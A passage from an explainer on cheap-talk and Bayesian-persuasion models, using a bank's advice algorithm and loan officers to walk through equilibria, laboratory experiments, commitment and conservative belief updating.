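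For an applicant whose true chance is 0.5, the bank wants a decision of 0.5 and the officer wants 0.55, but the officer decides 0.317, which is far too low for both. The bank cannot fix this by recommending the middle interval, because the officer would then decide 0.75, which is further from 0.5. Reporting exactly 0.5 would not work either, because if the officer believed such reports, the bank would also make them for somewhat stronger applicants.

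If the gap between the two ideals is *b* instead of 0.05, each interval is 4*b* shorter than the one below. An equilibrium with *N* intervals then exists only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1:

| Gap between the two ideals | Largest number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

Once the gap reaches 0.25, the advice carries no information, so the officer makes the same decision for everyone. Even a gap of 0.001 leaves the officer with only 22 possible decisions.

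Xu and Dean mistakenly write that the largest number of intervals is "nondecreasing" in the disagreement; it is nonincreasing. Their next sentence has the direction right, as does Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey of cheap-talk experiments, which is also called *Strategic Information Transmission*.

With a gap of 0.05 there are three equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one a bank and its officers would reach. Crawford and Sobel favoured the one with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before they know the facts of the case. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give another reason. They show that if the two sides keep adjusting to each other's latest rule, they converge on a single informative equilibrium. The result requires a regularity condition and monotonic rules, meaning that a stronger applicant never gets a lower recommendation and a higher recommendation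 never leads to a lower decision.

This is consistent with the alternating game, where adjustment never settles, because that game runs in log odds. On that scale a probability of 0 is infinitely far away, so the designer can keep dividing the odds without ever giving two applicants the same number. A designer who instead subtracts 0.05 from each probability soon reaches the bottom of the scale. After the first adjustment, everyone with a chance below 0.05 appears as 0, and the officer can no longer tell them apart.

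### What suspicion costs each side

With squared losses, there is a short way to compare outcomes, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out. The officer's expected loss is the variance in *m* that remains after the officer has seen the recommendation. The designer's expected loss is the same variance plus the square of the gap, here 0.0025. An interval of length *w* has a variance of *w*²/12 and contains a share *w* of the applicants, so it contributes *w*³/12:

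(0.533³ + 0.333³ + 0.133³) / 12 = 0.016

The table compares this equilibrium with three other situations. It leaves out small effects at the edges of the scale, where a decision or recommendation would fall outside it.

| Situation | Designer's loss | Officer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is guaranteed to be true | 0.0025 | 0 |
| The designer shades and the officer believes the number | 0 | 0.0025 |
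| The officer is wary, with three intervals | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| The officer is wary, with babbling | 0.086 | 0.083 |

When the officer expects shading, the designer's freedom to shade the advice hurts both of them. Under guaranteed honesty, the officer loses nothing and decisions are always 0.05 higher than the designer wants. In the three-interval equilibrium, the designer's loss is about seven times as large, and the officer's decisions are typically off by about 0.13.

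The designer does not change the average decision in return. The officer adds 0.05 to the midpoint of every interval, so the average decision is 0.55 whether the recommendations are honest, coarse or meaningless. A bank in this position would do better if it could bind itself to giving honest recommendations, which is one form of commitment.

A naive officer takes the number on the screen as the true chance and adds 0.05. The designer therefore shows *m* − 0.05, and the decision is *m*. Every decision is 0.05 lower than the officer wants, and the officer doesn't know it, but each one still reflects the applicant's exact chance. The naive officer's loss is less than a sixth of the wary officer's.

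In this example, a naive officer does better than a wary one when the gap is below about 0.29. Above that, an officer would do better to ignore the algorithm. But a wary officer can't just choose to be naive. If the bank always subtracted 0.05, an officer who knew about the subtraction would add 0.10 and lose nothing. A bank that expected this would subtract more. The officer's suspicion is reasonable at every step, even though it leaves both sides worse off.

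### When the two sides agree about extreme cases

Crawford and Sobel's limit on the number of intervals requires the two sides to disagree in every case, but in Xu and Dean's log-odds model they agree at both ends. An officer who doubles the odds still gives a decision of 0 to an applicant who is certain to default and a decision of 1 to an applicant who is certain to repay, as the designer wants. Xu and Dean therefore apply the theorem only to the cases in the middle, for example those from 0.05 to 0.95, where they argue the two sides have a real conflict.

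Without that restriction, there is no limit on the number of intervals. *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) restates Gordon's earlier result about senders whose bias is "outward", meaning that at each end of the scale the sender's ideal decision is at least as extreme as the receiver's. The log-odds model qualifies because the sender and receiver agree exactly at both ends. Such games have an equilibrium for every number of intervals from two upward.

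The extra intervals add little information here. If δ is 2 and all values of *m* are equally likely, the equilibrium with two intervals has its boundary at 0.70. With three intervals the boundaries are at 0.69 and 0.94, and a fourth interval adds one near 0.99. The new detail only concerns applicants who are nearly certain to repay. For everyone below 0.69, the officer still learns only that the applicant is in that group.

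The restriction does affect Xu and Dean's claim that extreme disagreement leaves only babbling. The claim holds in the uniform example but not in the full log-odds model. In that model, even an officer who multiplies the odds by 20 can learn something from the algorithm, because in one equilibrium the recommendation reveals whether the applicant is above or below 0.94.

Removing the extreme cases also changes the equilibrium for the remaining applicants. In the equilibrium with three intervals, the officer makes the same decision for everyone between 0.94 and 1. If the scale stopped at 0.95, the officer would make a lower decision on the same recommendation, and the designer would have to move the boundaries. Xu and Dean's version therefore fits a bank that handles near-certain cases separately and tells its officers that it does.

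### Cheap talk in the laboratory

The theory assumes that both sides reason perfectly and know that the other does too. Cai and Wang (2003) tested it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, published in a journal in 2006. Their participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, all equally likely) and sent a message about it. The sender could name one of the five numbers or have the computer pick one at random from a set the sender chose. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9.

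Receivers earned the most when their choice matched the secret number. Senders earned the most when the receiver's choice was higher than the secret number by a fixed gap. Both players knew the gap, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two people played each other more than once.

Cai and Wang measured honesty by the correlation between secret numbers and messages, and trust by the correlation between messages and choices. They compared both with the most informative equilibrium:

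| Gap | Honesty, predicted | Honesty, observed | Trust, predicted | Trust, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, people communicated less as their aims diverged. But at every gap above 0.5, senders revealed more and receivers believed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. At a gap of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information, so a receiver should choose 5 whatever the message. Receivers instead chose 2.8 on average after a message of 1, and 6.6 after a message of 9.

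The extra honesty and trust did not always lead to better choices. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice was slightly lower than predicted. Cai and Wang suggest that people were often mismatched, as when an honest sender met a receiver who discounted the message or a trusting receiver met a sender who exaggerated.

At a gap of 4, senders also gained some influence over the average choice, which should be impossible in equilibrium. Cai and Wang's counts imply that receivers chose 5.6 on average, while the secret numbers averaged 4.9. Senders earned 37 points per round instead of the predicted 29, and receivers earned 66 instead of 72. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have earned more than the average receiver did.

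Cai and Wang sorted participants by how many steps ahead they seemed to think, and the types resemble moves in the alternating game. At the first step, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. At the second, senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, in effect a shaded recommendation, and receivers subtracted 4 from the message. At the third, senders said 9 whatever the secret number was, and receivers always chose 5. Of the 32 people who played 31 rounds at a gap of 4, only two consistently told the truth as senders, while eight exaggerated by the gap and ten nearly always said 9. Only three consistently believed the message as receivers.

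Cai and Wang calculated that, given the messages senders actually sent, a receiver who believed everything would expect 58 points, one who ignored everything 72, and one who responded in the best possible way 77. This is consistent with the loan example, where believing the advice is better than ignoring it only if the gap is below about 0.29 of the scale. The gap here was 4, which is half the distance from 1 to 9.

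Experience did not move these participants towards equilibrium. The correlation between secret numbers and messages was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. Participants may have needed more practice or more feedback. In an earlier experiment that Cai and Wang cite, participants played 60 rounds and saw a summary of how others had played, and receivers became less gullible. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), each receiver had two competing senders whose aims were private. The senders exaggerated more and more, and communication broke down.

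The main pattern has held up well across studies. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese participants. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, conclude from 25 years of experiments that less information gets through as the two sides' aims diverge, but that there is little to no support for the specific messages and choices the theory predicts.

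One possible explanation is that receivers defer to a sender who seems to be an expert. Cai and Wang tested this by making the sender's own information wrong some of the time, but participants still communicated too much. Another is that people dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, separated that motive from strategy. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to what the senders believed about the other players, meaning that those senders told the truth because they expected to benefit from it.

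A bank's algorithm would not be limited by a distaste for lying or by a student's limited patience for working out what the other side expects. Its designer could estimate how officers respond to each number and choose its advice accordingly. Cai and Wang's data give a rough idea of how much a sender could gain this way at a gap of 4. A sender who always told the truth would expect 23 points per round, while one who chose the best message given the receivers' actual behaviour would expect 50. In equilibrium, where receivers ignore every message, senders get 29.

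## How much can an algorithm achieve when its reporting rule is fixed and known?

A bank whose officers distrust its numbers can commit to a published reporting rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much influence a designer who makes such a commitment has in *Bayesian Persuasion*. The decision-maker in their model knows the rule, knows that the designer chose it for selfish reasons, updates correctly by Bayes' rule, and then chooses the action that is best for them.

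In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report every finding honestly but chooses which investigations to run. By choosing the right ones, the prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

The same thing can happen with loans. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.60. Suppose that a quarter of applicants would repay, and that a loan officer approves only those with at least a 0.60 chance of repaying. The bank earns a flat fee on every loan, so it wants as many approvals as possible. For now, suppose its algorithm predicts perfectly who will repay.

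Without advice, the officer denies everyone. If the algorithm reveals everything it knows, the officer approves the 25% who will repay. The bank can do better with the following rule, shown for 1,200 applicants:

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Will default | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Share who repay | 60% | 0% | 25% |

The algorithm marks every repayer and two in nine defaulters green. An officer who knows this rule works out that a green applicant has a 0.60 chance of repaying, and approves all 500 of them, for an approval rate of 41.7%.

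### Why no rule can do better

Under any rule, the officer's posteriors must average out to the prior, so advice can sort the applicants but cannot make them look better on average than they are. Here 500 applicants have a posterior of 0.60 and 700 have a posterior of 0, which averages to the prior of 0.25.

The limit on approvals follows in two lines. Let *a* be the share of applicants the officer approves and *q* the officer's threshold. The posterior is at least *q* for everyone approved and at least 0 for everyone else, so

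prior ≥ *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × 0

*a* ≤ prior / *q*

With a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.60, *a* is at most 0.417, which the rule in the table achieves. Any other rule wastes some of the repayers. If green meant a 0.80 chance of repayment, each approval would use more repayers than the threshold requires. Any repayers marked red would not help to get anyone approved.

At exactly 0.60 the officer is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the decision-maker then does what the designer prefers. A bank that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can mark 199 defaulters green instead of 200.

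Averaging is also the only constraint. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some rule can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, and they give a formula for finding it:

P(message | truth) = P(truth | message) × P(message) / P(truth)

For a green mark on a defaulter, this gives 0.4 × 0.417 / 0.75, or two in nine.

Knowing the rule partly protects the officer. An officer who always believed the screen would approve all 1,200 applicants if it showed 0.60 for each. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives the designer more than commitment does, as long as the decision-maker updates correctly. With cheap talk, this bank would get no approvals, because it would mark every file green and the officer would ignore the marks.

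### Finding the best rule from a graph

The bank's payoff can be graphed against the probability of repayment that the officer assigns. The payoff is 0 below 0.60, where the officer denies the loan, and 1 at 0.60 or above. A rule with two messages gives two points on this graph, one for each message. The bank's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them.

Full disclosure connects the points at probabilities 0 and 1, and that line has a height of 0.25 at the prior of 0.25. The best rule connects the points at 0 and 0.60, and this steeper line has a height of 0.417 at the same prior.

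The general solution is to stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph, which traces what mathematicians call the concave envelope. The string's height at the prior is the most the designer can get, and the points where the section of string over the prior touches the graph are the posteriors the best rule produces.

The shape of the graph determines whether the designer wants to inform the decision-maker at all. If the officer sets a loan amount in proportion to the probability of repayment, and the bank only wants to lend more in total, the graph is a straight line. The string then lies along the graph, and no reporting rule changes the average loan.

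If the graph curves upward, the designer does best by revealing everything. The bank in the earlier cheap-talk example would therefore report every applicant's exact chance if it could commit to a reporting rule. Hiding information helps the bank in this example because the officer's decision jumps at a threshold.

A real algorithm cannot predict with certainty who will repay. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by treating the designer's best available information as the truth to be reported. Suppose an algorithm's estimates are accurate on average and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the screen shows the exact estimate, an officer who requires at least a 0.60 chance of repayment approves 40% of applicants. If it shows only green or red, and green covers every estimate above 0.20, green applicants have an average repayment chance of 0.60, so the officer approves all of them, or 80% of applicants.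 The bank can therefore double the approval rate through its choice of cutoff, without reporting anything false.

### Who gains from the advice

An officer with a threshold of 0.60 might, for example, gain 2 points from each loan that is repaid and lose 3 from each default. For the original 1,200 applicants, the outcomes are:

| Reporting rule | Loans approved | Officer's points |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 |
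| Full disclosure | 300 | 600 |
| Green for repayers and 100 defaulters | 400 | 300 |
| Green for repayers and 200 defaulters | 500 | 0 |

Each extra defaulter marked green earns the bank another fee and takes 3 points from the officer. The bank keeps adding defaulters until the officer is no better off than with no algorithm, although full disclosure would have been worth 600 points to the officer. The advice can't leave the officer worse off, because an officer who updates correctly would ignore advice that did.

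The designer does not always take the whole benefit. In the example where the bank chooses to report exact chances, the officer loses nothing. The result here is lopsided because the decision is yes-or-no and the bank always wants a yes.

A stricter officer gets better information. At a threshold of 0.90, the bank could mark only 33 defaulters green alongside the 300 repayers, compared with 700 at a threshold of 0.30. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication. An officer with a real threshold of 0.60 would therefore benefit from convincing the bank that it was 0.90, earning 501 points instead of 0.

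### What keeps the bank to its rule?

Once the officer trusts the green mark, the bank has an incentive to give it to more applicants who would default. Software makes it easier to follow a rule consistently because the same code runs on every file. But the bank can change the code, and the officer sees only the colour of the mark.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is plausible. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want to publish it in a major journal. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds that a school can commit by publishing its grading policy. A bank could similarly publish its rule and let an outside auditor check that the code in use matches it.

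Sometimes outsiders can hold a sender to its rule by seeing only the total number of each message. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a rule credible if the sender cannot profit by changing who gets which message while keeping those totals the same. The rule that produces 500 green marks in the loan example is credible because a bank that earns a flat fee gains nothing by swapping one applicant for another. Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible when the sender's payoff does not depend on the truth.

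Their example of a failure is a used-car dealer with 30% good cars. The dealer would like to commit to passing all the good cars and three in seven of the bad ones, so that 60% pass. But an unsold good car is worth more to the dealer than an unsold bad one, so the dealer gains by failing all the good cars and passing an equal number of additional bad ones in their place, which keeps the pass rate at 60%. Buyers expect this, so no useful communication is possible. A bank that earned more from borrowers who fall behind would have the same problem.

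Officers can also check how the loans turn out. If the bank follows its rule, about 60% of green applicants repay, but chance typically moves that figure by about 5 percentage points in a batch of 100 loans and 2 points in a batch of 500. Officers therefore have trouble telling a bank that cheats slightly from one that is unlucky. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2024) studies a sender who is credible only because it wants to keep a good public record. Reputation can replace commitment under some conditions, but the paper finds that persuasion is often inefficient when all the feedback is public.

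The bank may need less credibility if officers learn from experience. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), the decision-maker doesn't know the current rule and responds approximately optimally to past messages and outcomes. The designer can still do almost as well as if the decision-maker knew the rule, or better. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) points out that cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion are equivalent in this setting, because the decision-maker chooses a response without knowing the rule.

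### Reaching the same result without commitment

Some advisers want people to follow their advice for its own sake. Mutluer (2025), in *Influence Motivated Communication*, models an expert who gains from every sale and also whenever the customer follows the expert's recommendation. A software vendor might have similar motives if its contract depended on how often officers followed its recommendations.

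The customer in this model also has a private opinion of the product. Suppose half of all products are good and the customer's opinion is right 75% of the time. If the expert values a sale less than three times as much as being followed, there is exactly one equilibrium in which the advice is informative. In it, the expert recommends every good product and a third of the bad ones, the same rule that a purely sales-driven expert would choose under commitment. Recommending everything would backfire, because customers would reject the advice more often.

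The expert's advice is the same in Mutluer's equilibrium as under commitment, but the customer's decisions differ. Under commitment, the customer always follows a positive recommendation, whereas in Mutluer's equilibrium a customer with a negative opinion sometimes rejects it. If the expert values a sale as much as being followed, such a customer buys only a third of the time. The equilibrium also depends on the customer having a private opinion, because the expert's advice would be uninformative without one.

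A bank might instead run several models on the same file and show the officer only the most favourable result. Arieli and Stewart (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that a sender who secretly chooses tests and discloses only some of the results can still do as well as one committed to a fixed, known reporting rule. This requires that the sender can always run at least one test, and that the receiver has a response bad enough for the sender to deter cheating.

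In one example, half of all products are good, and a buyer needs to be at least 75% sure that a product is good before buying it. Half of sellers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. Good products always pass, and bad ones pass 20% of the time. Sellers run the test as often as they can and show one pass if they get any. A pass from a single test would mean an 83% chance that the product is good. The buyer knows that the seller may have tried several times and lowers this to 75%, which is still enough to buy. Two thirds of products sell, the same share as under commitment.

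Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a conclusion less favourable to the sender. In their model, the sender publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more. But a prosecutor facing a yes-or-no verdict can still do as well as under full commitment, because extra evidence doesn't help once the judge is either ready to convict or certain of innocence.

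The result can change when there are more than two options. Suppose an officer can deny a loan, approve a small one or approve a large one. If the published test leads to a small loan, the bank is tempted to run another test and show the result only if it justifies a large loan. When the bank shows nothing more, the officer therefore suspects it of hiding a result. Dai and colleagues prove that this can leave the sender (here, the bank) worse off than under full commitment if the receiver (the officer) is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run. If the receiver knows the maximum, the sender can run that many and show all the results.

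The two papers also differ in what receivers may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart allow any belief, which makes cheating easier to deter, while Dai and colleagues require beliefs to fit the evidence disclosed.

A designer can also commit to payments instead of a reporting rule. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that this can match the payoffs of suitable persuasion benchmarks, but the designer is then using payments as well as a recommendation.

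### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested the theory with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The prior probability of red was 1/3, and the receiver should guess red only if the sender's message raises it to at least 1/2. The sender's best rule is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. With full commitment to this rule, the sender should get a guess of red two thirds of the time.

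Senders first announced a rule for how often they would send each message for each colour. In some groups this rule always applied. In others it applied with 80% or 20% probability, and otherwise the message came from a second rule that the sender chose privately after seeing the ball. Senders could lie in half of the groups. In the other half, they could only tell the truth or send an empty message. Each person played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis used the last ten.

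Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Lying allowed, predicted | Lying allowed, observed | No lying, predicted | No lying, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

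Commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not, both in the direction the theory predicts. When senders can neither lie nor commit, silence looks suspicious, so the truth comes out. Senders who can commit can make silence less suspicious by promising in advance to stay silent about the red ball and some of the blue ones.

Receivers also took commitment into account. Their guesses depended strongly on the announced rule when it always applied, but hardly at all when it applied only 20% of the time.

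The theory predicted the sizes of the effects less well. Under full commitment, banning lies should have made no difference, but messages were much more informative with the ban. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who acted as if they had no commitment power. In the 80% groups, about 30% of strategies fit this description when lying was allowed, and 33% when it was banned. These senders said "red" whatever the colour when they could lie, which told the receiver nothing, and revealed almost everything when they couldn't. Another 46% of strategies in the 80% group that allowed lying were close to the theory's prediction.

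In other experiments, senders came closer to the optimum. In a simpler design by Aristidou and colleagues, senders' average strategies were close to the prediction, according to *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), an earlier version of the paper. In a study by Nguyen, senders chose from a short list of ready-made rules, and many chose the best one given how receivers behaved. A bank's software could calculate the best rule, so students' mistakes in designing one are weak evidence about what a bank could achieve.

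The receivers' behaviour is more relevant to a bank. Most guessed red more often as the evidence for red grew, but they did not all switch at 50%, so a message that made red only just as likely as blue failed to persuade some of them. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the sender's best rule against these receivers under full commitment with lying allowed. Its correlation is 0.60 instead of 0.50, which means telling the truth about roughly 63% of blue draws instead of half.

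## Do errors in weighing evidence make people easier to steer?

In the loan example with a prior of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.60, a bank that commits to a reporting rule can get at most 41.7% of applicants approved. That limit assumes an officer who weighs evidence correctly, and many people don't. In a standard model of conservative updating, which Pan and colleagues use, a person covers only a fixed share α of the distance from the prior to the correct posterior:

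belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × correct posterior

An officer with an α of 1 updates correctly, and one with an α of 0 does not update at all. The formula resembles the weight of advice, but α applies to what the recommendation implies under Bayes' rule, not to the number displayed.

The officer approves an applicant when this belief reaches the threshold *q*. Solving for the correct posterior shows how strong the evidence behind a green mark has to be:

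cutoff = prior + (*q* − prior) / α

The highest possible approval rate is then the prior divided by this cutoff rather than by *q*. If α is 0.7, the cutoff is 0.25 + 0.35/0.7 = 0.75, and the bank can get at most 33.3% of applicants approved.

Since no posterior can exceed 1, there is a value of α below which no message works:

minimum α = (*q* − prior) / (1 − prior) = 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.467

An officer with an α of 0.4 who learns for certain that an applicant will repay raises their estimate of the probability of repayment only from 0.25 to 0.55, and still denies the loan. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of advice of 39%, which suggests that values of α this low are plausible, although it does not measure α because an advisor who might be wrong deserves less than full weight.

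The same formula can describe overreaction if α is above 1 and beliefs stay between 0 and 1. With an α of 1.4, the cutoff falls to 0.50, and the bank can get half of all applicants approved, which is more than it could if the officer updated correctly.

### Who gains from the error?

Suppose the officer's payoff is the true chance of repayment minus 0.60 for approving an applicant, and 0 for denying one. For the table, also suppose the bank knows α and chooses the best rule for itself.

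| α | Cutoff | Approval rate | Officer's average gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 26.3% | +0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 33.3% | +0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 41.7% | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 50.0% | −0.05 |

In this example, underreaction protects the officer with an α of 0.7, who approves only applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying because weaker evidence would not have been enough. The overreacting officer is worse off than if they ignored the algorithm, because they believe that green applicants have a 0.60 chance of repaying when only half of them will.

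The protection disappears abruptly when α drops below 0.467. As α falls towards that threshold, the bank has to reveal more, and the officer's gain rises to 0.10, the value of full disclosure. Just below the threshold, the officer denies everyone and gains nothing. The protection also depends on the bank knowing α. If the bank designs its green mark for a correct updater, an officer with an α of 0.7 reaches a belief of only 0.495 and denies everyone.

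Pan and colleagues prove that a single message never leaves a conservative updater worse off than no advice, however many options the person has. If a message leads the officer to switch from the default to another option, the default was at least as good at the prior, and the new option is at least as good at the officer's new belief. The correct posterior lies further along the line from the prior through that belief. Expected payoffs change linearly with probabilities, so the new option is at least as good there too. An overreacting officer's belief goes past the correct posterior, so the argument fails.

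The officer is sometimes better off when the bank knows α. In an example from Pan and colleagues with three options, an officer with an α of 0.2 gains nothing from a bank that assumes correct updating, because the evidence it provides is too weak to change any decision. A bank that knows α provides stronger evidence, and the officer gains 0.33. With an α of one third, however, the officer gains more from the bank that assumes correct updating (0.30) than from the bank that knows α (0.25).

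### Sending more than one message

The bank can get around some of this protection by spreading its evidence over several messages. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a person who updates after each message and treats the resulting belief as the prior for the next one. If the person updates correctly, the designer gains nothing from splitting the evidence, because one message can have the same effect as the whole sequence.

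Repetition helps steer a conservative updater. The officer with an α of 0.4 moves from 0.25 to 0.55 after the first proof that an applicant will repay. A second proof moves the officer 40% of the remaining distance to 1, reaching 0.73, which is enough for approval. Two messages can therefore get every repayer approved (a quarter of all applicants), while one message would get nobody approved.

The bank can also try again to persuade the officer after a red mark. For the officer with an α of 0.7 and 1,200 applicants, the best single-message rule marks 300 repayers and 100 defaulters green. The 800 applicants marked red are therefore all defaulters, but the officer still gives each of them a 0.075 chance of repaying.

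The bank can now announce another round for the red files, in which it will give a green mark to any repayers and to 1.7% of defaulters. No repayers are left, but the officer doesn't fully believe that, so a green mark raises the officer's belief that the borrower will repay to 0.60. The officer approves about 14 more loans, all of which default. The no-harm result for single messages therefore doesn't cover the decisions that later messages add.

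Azrieli and Das prove that a designer can gain by sending a conservative updater several messages whenever the person has two options, the designer always wants the same one, and the person wouldn't choose it anyway. They find the same when the designer's and the person's aims differ by a fixed amount, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, except that the designer can commit. But even a very long sequence of messages has a limited effect. Azrieli and Das contrast this with earlier work showing that a designer can produce any beliefs it wants in people who treat overlapping messages as independent.

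Repetition does not work on every underreacting person. According to Azrieli and Das, Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that the designer gains nothing from presenting evidence in sequence if the updating rule is "divisible", meaning the person reaches the same belief whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. An officer who counts every piece of evidence at 70% of its weight in log odds has this property, because 70% of the combined weight of two pieces equals 70% of the first plus 70% of the second.

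As with averaging, the two kinds of officer can be hard to tell apart. At an α of 0.7, the cutoff is 0.75 for an officer who is conservative in probabilities and 0.74 for one who is conservative in log odds. But at an α of 0.4, no single message persuades the first officer, while the second approves anyone with at least a 0.93 chance.

### Learning α from decisions

A bank can't see an officer's beliefs, but it can infer them from the officer's decisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, illustrate this with two coins, one fair and one that lands on heads 90% of the time. You pick one at random, flip it and get heads. The chance that it is the fair coin is now 0.36. Someone then offers you another flip of the same coin for $1, with a prize of $1.40 for heads. If you correctly put the chance of the fair coin at 0.36, the bet is worth taking. If you care only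 about the average payoff and refuse, you must still put that chance above 0.46, so you have moved less than a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.36.

The same method can test whether a loan officer's α is above or below 0.7. The bank sets the green mark at 0.75, the cutoff for an officer whose α is exactly 0.7. If the officer approves a green applicant, α is at least 0.7, and if the officer denies one, α is at most 0.7. Decisions on red applicants give no information about α. One applicant in three is green under this rule, so the test takes three files on average. Chen, Lin and colleagues prove that no other procedure needs fewer files on average in the worst case, even one that changes the rule as results come in.

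When there are more options, a linear program finds the best test, and sometimes one message is enough. Suppose an officer has a prior of 0.5, denies below 0.3, approves above 0.7 and refers everyone in between to a colleague. If the marks imply posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, either mark would put an officer with an α of 0.5 exactly on a boundary. The first decision therefore shows whether the officer's α is above or below 0.5.

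The bank can find α to any precision by repeating such tests, with a new threshold each time that halves the possible range. But the bank loses approvals by testing. Pan and colleagues ask how it can learn α while losing as few as possible. They measure the loss by regret, the total shortfall over *T* files compared with a bank that knew α from the start.

Overestimating α hurts the bank far more than underestimating it. If the true α is 0.7 and the bank designs its rule for 0.65, the officer approves 31.7% of applicants instead of 33.3%. If the bank designs the rule for 0.75, the green mark is slightly too weak to persuade the officer, who approves nobody. An online seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay has the same problem, because a price that is slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one that is slightly too low loses a few cents.

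Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts from the lowest α at which persuasion is possible and raises its guess in equal steps. When the officer denies a green applicant, the bank returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. For an officer with an α of 0.7, this takes 18 green files, and the officer denies four of them. By then the bank knows α to within 0.004, and with the rule it can safely use, it loses less than 0.1 percentage points of approvals.

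The regret grows no faster than log log *T*, compared with log *T* for simple halving. If the number of files goes from a thousand to a million, log *T* doubles, while log log *T* increases by only 1 (in base 2). Pan and colleagues prove that no strategy can make regret grow more slowly in the worst case, and they extend the algorithm to any finite number of options and possible facts. A bank that knows the officer's prior and payoffs can therefore learn an unknown α with very little regret. If the prior is also unknown, the same rate is still possible with two options, but in general regret must grow at least as fast as log *T*.

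The result assumes that the officer responds to each file separately and without noise. If officers sometimes deny a good applicant by accident, a single denial is no longer conclusive, and Pan and colleagues leave noisy feedback as an open problem. An officer who understood the process could also manipulate it. By denying some green applicants early on, an officer with an α of 0.7 could pass for one with an α of 0.5 and receive stronger evidence afterward, worth 0.09 per applicant instead of 0.05.

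### When the adviser is on the person's side

Errors in updating also cause problems for an adviser who wants only what is best for the person. Suppose a test divides applicants into one group with a 0.50 chance of repaying and another with no chance. The overreacting officer with an α of 1.4 approves the better group and ends up 0.05 per applicant worse off on average than with no test. A perfect test would have gained the officer 0.10.

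Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh (2026), in *Inform and Persuade*, prove a general version of this for choices between a safe option and a risky one. If the person misjudges the evidence or overlooks some of what is at stake, partial information can be worse than none. But full disclosure is still best if the distortions are moderate and monotone, so that stronger evidence still produces a stronger belief.

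The January 2026 version of *Inform and persuade* applies this to vivax malaria. A course of drugs can clear dormant parasites from the liver, but it can destroy red blood cells in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. A clinician can order either a simple, moderately accurate test for the deficiency or a highly accurate laboratory test. A patient who gives too much weight to a reassuring result from the simple test might take a drug they should have avoided.

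Most decision aids resemble the simple test, so even "full disclosure" of their estimates gives only partial information about the applicant. If a lender's algorithm could only distinguish applicants with a 0.50 chance from those with no chance, a well-meaning lender would do best not to show the overreacting officer its results.

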